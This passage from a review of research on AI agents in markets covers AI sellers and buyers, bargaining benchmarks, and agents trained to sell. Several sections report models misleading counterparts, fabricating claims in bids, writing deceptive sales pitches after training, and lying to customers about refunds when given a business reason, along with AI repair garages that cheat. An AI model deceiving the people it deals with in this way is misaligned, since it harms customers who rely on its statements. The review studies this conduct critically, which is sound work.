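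This is the only experiment here in which an AI's pressure changed what customers did with their own money for a year. It is less clear that their trust changed. The borrowers already owed the money, so the AI wasn't cheating them, and a missed payment can result from resentment, a weaker sense of obligation or a lack of money. They also couldn't move an existing debt to another lender. The AI read from scripts in a recognizably synthetic voice, so the result is a weak guide to newer systems.

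The company's only short-run gain to offset the loss was lower wage costs. Even counting that saving, human callers were better value than AI callers on all but the smallest debts, where the two were equal.

### What a single session can miss

Customers in Erlei's study learned how their experts had treated them only after making all their decisions, so the share who entered the market reflects the distrust they brought with them, not any that the AI created. To test whether trust erodes, researchers would have to let people get cheated, find out and choose again.

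Repeated cheating might not drive customers out of a market. Erlei and Meub ran the same market for 16 rounds with AI agents as both customers and experts. Most customers learned to enter as prices fell, even though the experts kept cheating. People might behave differently, since they hold grudges and language models may not.

The stakes were also small. A data leak cost participants 60 cents, and readers gave up their book for a dollar. Losses that small give people little reason to leave a market. An AI that persuaded someone to take the wrong mortgage would be a harsher test, but nobody could ethically run that experiment.

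Finally, Erlei's customers knew that they faced an AI because the instructions told them. Outside the laboratory people may not know, and that can greatly affect sales. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which an AI phoned borrowers with an attractive offer to renew their loans. It sold as well as proficient human callers when it did not disclose that it was an AI, but its success rate fell by 80% when it said so at the start of the call. The borrowers were turning down a good offer, so distrust of an honest AI seller can hurt its customers as well as the seller. The drop in sales also gives a dishonest AI seller a strong reason not to disclose what it is.

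## Markets where AI agents trade for people

Shoppers who face an AI seller can send their own AI to buy for them. A buying agent can compare hundreds of offers, read every clause and haggle for hours, so its owner might not need to trust the seller. Researchers have started to build markets like this. Real people own the goods in a few of them, but in most, language models play both the customers and the sellers.

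### A week of haggling at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the company set up for 69 of its own employees in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each volunteer then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without ever checking back with their owners. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods. (One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.)

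Anthropic also ran an experiment without telling the volunteers. It ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were real, and the volunteers didn't learn which run it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

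Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. Opus users also closed about two more deals each. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Volunteers who had told their agents to bargain hard did no better than the rest, after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the completed deals were not a random sample, so part of the price gap may come from Opus finding better trading partners.

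The volunteers rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Complaints in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, but not in the rankings given by 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, but the survey was also small enough to miss a moderate preference for Opus.

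Exploitation did not lead these volunteers to trade less because they did not notice it, although noticing was easier for them than it would be for real customers. They could compare four versions of their own results, whereas the owner of the bike would normally see one sale at $38 and have no way of knowing that it sold for $65 in another version. Someone who bought 50 items a year with the weaker agent would lose about $120 and might well recommend the service. In the survey, 46% of the volunteers said they would pay for an agent like this.

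Nobody in this market was trying to exploit anyone, so the losses came from a gap in skill. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that built the agents and were trading with colleagues, so they may have been unusually ready to think a Claude deal was fair. The deals they rated in the mixed runs were also hypothetical, and someone who had actually handed over the bike for $38 might have thought harder about the price.

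### Uneven agents and costly mistakes

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found similar gaps in simulated bargaining over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The selling agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buying agent had a budget. As a baseline, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest of their nine models, on both sides. Switching the buyer to a weaker model raised the average price by 1% to 2%, while switching the seller to a weaker model lowered it by 7% to 14%.

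Those percentages are shares of the sale price, although the paper describes the seller's loss as lost profit. A shop that buys something for $70 and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of the price but almost half of its profit. The average sale in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the figures.

The seller's choice of model also mattered more than the buyer's. The choice of buying agent changed the average discount by 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while the choice of selling agent changed it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If that holds generally, a shop gains much more than a shopper from paying for a better agent. But at Anthropic, the stronger model was worth about the same to buyers as to sellers.

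Some of the agents also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. A small Qwen model did worst at staying within its owner's budget, exceeding it in about 12% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the best agent. Several agents paid more than the list price, often after they told the seller their budget and the seller raised its offer to match. Others kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had named a final price.

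Agents with more to spend also bargained less. Agents with budgets well below the list price got discounts up to nearly nine percentage points larger than agents with generous budgets. The effect resembles personalized pricing. Richer customers pay more because their own agents concede sooner, even though the seller has collected no data about them.

The nine models are old by now, and newer ones fail less often at the basics. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained over cheap groceries and reached a deal in at least 97% of trials. The same model played both sides, so the test can't measure gaps between models.

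In some trials only one side knew the other's limit, and that side did worse with all five models, keeping only 28% to 42% of the gains from the trade. Suppose a seller will take any price above $1 for a bag of rice and the buyer will pay up to $2. A seller who knows the buyer's limit should be able to push the price toward $2, but with that share of the gains the seller would get only $1.28 to $1.42. Uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of trials, which worked as a tough bargaining position. Informed agents could see that a deal was possible and settled for less.

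The informed agents tried to mislead. Another model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even at a cost to themselves), and they averaged a little over 1, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In this market, dishonesty earned them nothing. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents bidding against each other for work deceived in more than 84% of cases without anyone telling them to. Explicit permission to deceive led them to fabricate more but didn't help them win.

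### Training an agent to sell

Ordinary models may be bad at swindling people because nobody has trained them to do it, but a company that wants more sales has a reason to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty customers, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, compared two pitches for each product, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

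The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Meta's Llama model, but they come from different training methods. One method gained 6.3 points in head-to-head contests and raised the rate of misleading pitches by 5.7%. The other gained 5.9 points and raised that rate by 14.0%. The rates were also low to begin with, so the 14.0% rise, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, means about three more misleading pitches per thousand. One misleading pitch described a watch case as made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

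The other model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, fits this pattern less well. Training raised the share of its pitches that were misleading from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%, but won it almost no extra sales. El and Zou also tested the Llama model's pitches on people, who chose the trained version over the original 520 times out of 925 (56%). These people were comparing two texts and did not use the product.

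The effect looks stronger when an agent is trained for profit and negotiates the price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to do this. As a seller, it moved the price in its own favor by 35% to 47% of the gap between the two sides' limits, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. Under one training method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buying was worse than walking away. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the possible gains from trade. Hadfield and Koh had warned about stubborn bargainers, and in this experiment stubborn bargaining reduced trade without any loss of trust.

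A specialized model can also outperform a much larger general-purpose one. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained to maximize a seller's earnings across many buyers and products. In simulated markets, it earned more for the seller than general-purpose models with over a trillion parameters, which tended to accept low offers too early. This matters for buying agents because shoppers will mostly use a general assistant, while a shop can afford to train a specialized model.

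*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 live websites that randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to a specialized sales agent called Javo, a general-purpose model with the same tools, or no agent. Among visitors who engaged with an agent, Javo turned 21.6% more into buyers than the general model did. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. The extra sales don't show that Javo misled anyone, since it may have been better at finding what customers wanted.

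Other evidence suggests that dishonesty depends on the model and its instructions at least as much as on commercial pressure. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in disputes over matters such as refunds, deposits and bills. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed. Then they gave it a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie. On average, the models lied in about a quarter of cases, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lied in fewer than 2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in just over half. When the instructions told the models to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the average rose to 69%, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still almost never lied.

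Liu and colleagues also trained models on rewards that favored the company, and this didn't measurably increase lying. Training for honesty reduced it. Their results differ from El and Zou's partly because the tasks differ. A customer either is or isn't owed a refund, whereas a sales pitch leaves plenty of room for exaggeration. So a company can buy an honest agent off the shelf, but many dishonest ones are also available.

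### Cheated customers who come back

Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1 for both the customers and the garages in the repair market of the earlier sections, where a working car is worth 10 and staying out is worth 1.6. In single-round markets with no rules binding the garages, no customers entered unless the garages were instructed to maximize both sides' total earnings. Self-interested garages and those with no stated goal asked 7 or 8 for a major repair and planned to do only the minor one. That would have been worth 5 to a customer on average, so staying out was sensible. Garages that cared about fairness mostly planned to be honest, but they attracted no customers either. Under a liability rule, every customer entered.

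Verifiability, which means that a garage can bill only for the work it did, gave mixed results. Customers strongly preferred garages that charged 4 for the minor repair and 7 for the major one, and avoided garages that charged 5 and 9. In theory, the lower prices should be a warning, because they include a markup of 2 on the minor repair and only 1 on the major one, so the garage earns most by doing the minor repair for everybody. Customers seem to have looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentive they gave the garage.

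Over 16 rounds the garages cut their prices, and from about the fourth round nearly every customer went to one. The table compares these markets with the human markets that Dulleck and colleagues ran in 2011. All of the markets had competing garages and no rules, and customers couldn't recognize a garage from one round to the next.

| Who traded | Customers who went in | Major faults left unfixed | Average price paid | Customers per busy garage |
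|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1, garages with no stated goal | 77% | almost 100% | 4.66 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1, garages out for themselves | 67% | 100% | 3.95 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, garages that care about fairness | 100% | 2% | 4.37 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1, garages that maximize total earnings | 100% | 6% | 3.43 | 3.5 |

Participation was similar in the selfish GPT-5.1 market and the human one. But about a quarter of customers with a major fault got it fixed in the human market, and none did at the selfish AI garages. Customers kept coming back because prices fell, but it was still a bad deal. Someone who pays 3.95 and has an even chance of a working car gains about 1 on average, which is less than the 1.6 from staying home.

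(Erlei and Meub report that these customers actually earned about 2.5 a round. With every major fault left unfixed, that seems possible only if well over half of the cars happened to have minor faults, so the earnings are a weaker guide than the prices and the cheating.)

Remedies that work on people did little to change how AI garages behaved. When customers could recognize garages that had cheated them, selfish AI garages still did the minor repair every time. Verifiability cut the share of major faults left unfixed from 73% to 53% in the human markets, but the share stayed at 97% or more with AI garages without a considerate goal. A considerate goal worked far better than these remedies, although garages that maximized total earnings lost money, which no real business could sustain.

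GPT-5.1 customers crowded into whichever garage looked cheapest, so one garage often served three of the four customers. Human customers spread out more. If buying agents all respond to low prices in the same way, a seller who learns to present one can win most of a market at once.

### Who keeps the savings

Buying agents have an easier job when the problem is a hidden fee. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played 200 renters and six sellers. The sellers advertised a daily rate of about $70 for cars that cost them $80 a day, and made up the difference with two fees. Renters could avoid the refueling fee only by filling the tank themselves, which software couldn't do for them. The other fee was for an add-on that the contract selected in advance, and a renter or an assistant could cancel it online.

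Car rental works like the hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's model. Renters who avoid the add-on fees get a cheap car at the expense of renters who pay them. If AI assistants let half of the renters avoid the fees, sellers may raise the daily rate for everybody, and people without an assistant would pay more through no choice of their own.

To test this, Huang and Xiao ran each simulated market for eight periods without assistants, saved its state, and then ran several copies of it for another 24. In one copy, nothing changed. In another, half of the renters got an assistant and the sellers could react. In a third, the renters got assistants but the sellers had to keep their old prices and terms. All the copies had the same renters and the same random events, such as a busy day that left a renter no time to collect a car, so the researchers could compare spending directly.

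Renters with an assistant saved $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't react and $8.70 when they could. Sellers reacted by raising the daily rate by about $4.40, which recovered roughly half of the fee income they had lost. About $5 of the $8.70 came from cheaper bills. The rest came from avoiding $120 taxis, which renters without an assistant had to take on the roughly 15% of days when they failed to book a car.

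People without an assistant spent an extra 38 cents a day, give or take 94 cents, out of a total of about $100, which is not a detectable burden. They paid a higher daily rate, but some sellers had stopped charging the fees, and a seller that drops a fee for one customer drops it for all. A simpler simulation, which used fixed rules instead of language models, had predicted a burden of $3.60.

The researchers needed thirty markets because the effect they were looking for was smaller than the noise. Two copies of the same market, with no assistants in either, could differ by about $2.60 a day by chance. Averaging over ten markets reduces that noise to about 80 cents, and averaging over thirty reduces it to under 50. Had the researchers stopped at ten markets, they would have reported that assistants harm people who don't have one, because those markets showed a burden of $1.71, give or take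 $1.61. The next twenty, which followed a plan the researchers had announced in advance, showed a saving of 28 cents, well within the noise.

Sellers could still bring the burden back. When they faced simple rule-based renters who never read the terms, they relied more on fees and obstructed cancellation at about half of their storefronts. People without assistants then paid an estimated $5.60 a day more, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Obstruction also made the assistants less effective. Renters with an assistant cancelled the add-on in time on 97% of rentals, compared with 36% without one, but the assisted figure fell to 13% when a seller accepted cancellations only by phone.

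There is also some evidence from real shoppers. Huang and Xiao cite a randomized experiment by Benjamin Lu and colleagues in an online marketplace, where a shopping tool showed people the full price, including fees, from the start. The tool eliminated most of its users' overpayment.

### Whose side the buying agent is on

A buying agent can replace trust in the seller on matters the agent can check, such as a fee in clause 14 or a lower price elsewhere. It does this less well for the quality of a repair, as the case of the GPT-5.1 customers shows. In both cases the owner has to trust the agent, and therefore the company that built it.

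The company that supplies a shopping agent may also be the shop. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes research by Shahidi and colleagues, who call an agent supplied by the shopping platform a "bowling-shoe" agent because the customer borrows it on site. It fits the platform well and needs no setup, but the platform has a reason to favor its own products and may never mention a competitor's. Most people who use such an agent will find it helpful and won't realize that the platform narrowed their choices first. A "bring-your-own" agent instead works for the user across many shops.

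The volunteers in Project Deal couldn't reliably tell a good agent from a weaker one, even with the results side by side. That makes a buying agent a credence good, like car repair, whose quality is hard to judge even after you've bought it. An agent that saves you $8 looks good even if it could have saved you $14. A provider could quietly take a commission for steering you to a slightly worse deal, and you would be unlikely to notice.

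Trusting one agent provider instead of many sellers has some advantages. Shoppers use their agent every day, unlike a roadside garage they visit once, so a provider that cheats them risks losing years of subscription fees. Reviewers can also test an agent on thousands of purchases, which no shopper could do for every shop. But if an agent that handled someone's groceries, insurance and flights turned out to favor sponsors, that person would have reason to doubt every purchase it had made.

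The distorted prices that Hadfield and Koh warn about would also affect people who don't use an agent. Agents' mistakes largely cancel out across many buyers if they are random and independent, but they add up if millions of people use the same agent and it favors one marketplace.

Sellers also have a say in which agents shoppers can use. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, which had accused Perplexity of accessing the site without permission. A platform may have fair reasons to keep out software it can't control. But if shops can refuse outside agents, shoppers who want an agent have to use the shop's own, so they still have to trust the seller.

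According to LaMontagne, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, announced in April that it would work with Google and Mastercard on ways to validate payments that agents make. This would help prove that you had authorized a purchase, but not that the agent had looked for the best one, which is closer to the kind of proof in Xie's model.

### What simulated shoppers can't tell us

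Simulations provide the strongest evidence when they study the AI agents themselves. If Opus bargains for people, a test of how Opus bargains is direct evidence, at least until the next model replaces it. Simulations provide much weaker evidence about whether people lose trust and trade less, because a language model has to stand in for the people.

The simulated renters opened the fine print on 82.5% of days, while studies of real online shoppers have found rates between 0.1% and 1%. Huang and Xiao had decided in advance that renters who read this much would fail their check. After the renters failed it, the researchers followed a fallback plan, also set in advance, and described the results as a market of careful readers who don't act on what they read. Real renters may be more like the rule-based ones who never read, and sellers relied more on fees in that version.

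Simulated customers can be too distrustful as well as too trusting. GPT-5.1 customers usually refused to enter a one-round repair market without rules, while nearly half of the people in Erlei's experiment entered one even with AI experts. Yet after a few rounds, GPT-5.1 customers accepted almost constant cheating. A researcher who relied only on the simulations would predict too little trade at the start and might predict too much later.

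Huang and Xiao also say that language models are bad at handling the option of not buying, citing Liang Chen's 2026 paper *Simulated customers never walk away*. If simulated customers generally don't leave, they are unsuitable for measuring whether people leave a market.

In some simulations, the researchers decide in advance how trust works. Liu and colleagues wrote a rule that made their customer agent lose the most trust when it caught a lie and slowly regain it after honest dealings. Among the models that lied often enough to compare, lies succeeded 58% of the time against customers who began with high trust and 18% against those who began with low trust, largely because the design also made trusting customers check less. The result is useful for comparing models but, as the researchers say, it isn't an estimate of how people's trust changes.

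Running more simulations doesn't correct a bias in the model that plays the renters. The thirty simulated rental markets gave a precise result for one set of models, but the same model played every renter, with different tasks. If its renters read too much or forgive too easily, that error is present in all thirty markets, and averaging them only makes the result look more certain.

Anthropic's market comes closest to the missing experiment because its volunteers had things to sell. To measure trust, the company could show each volunteer how much the weaker agent had cost them, reopen the market a month later, and count how many returned.
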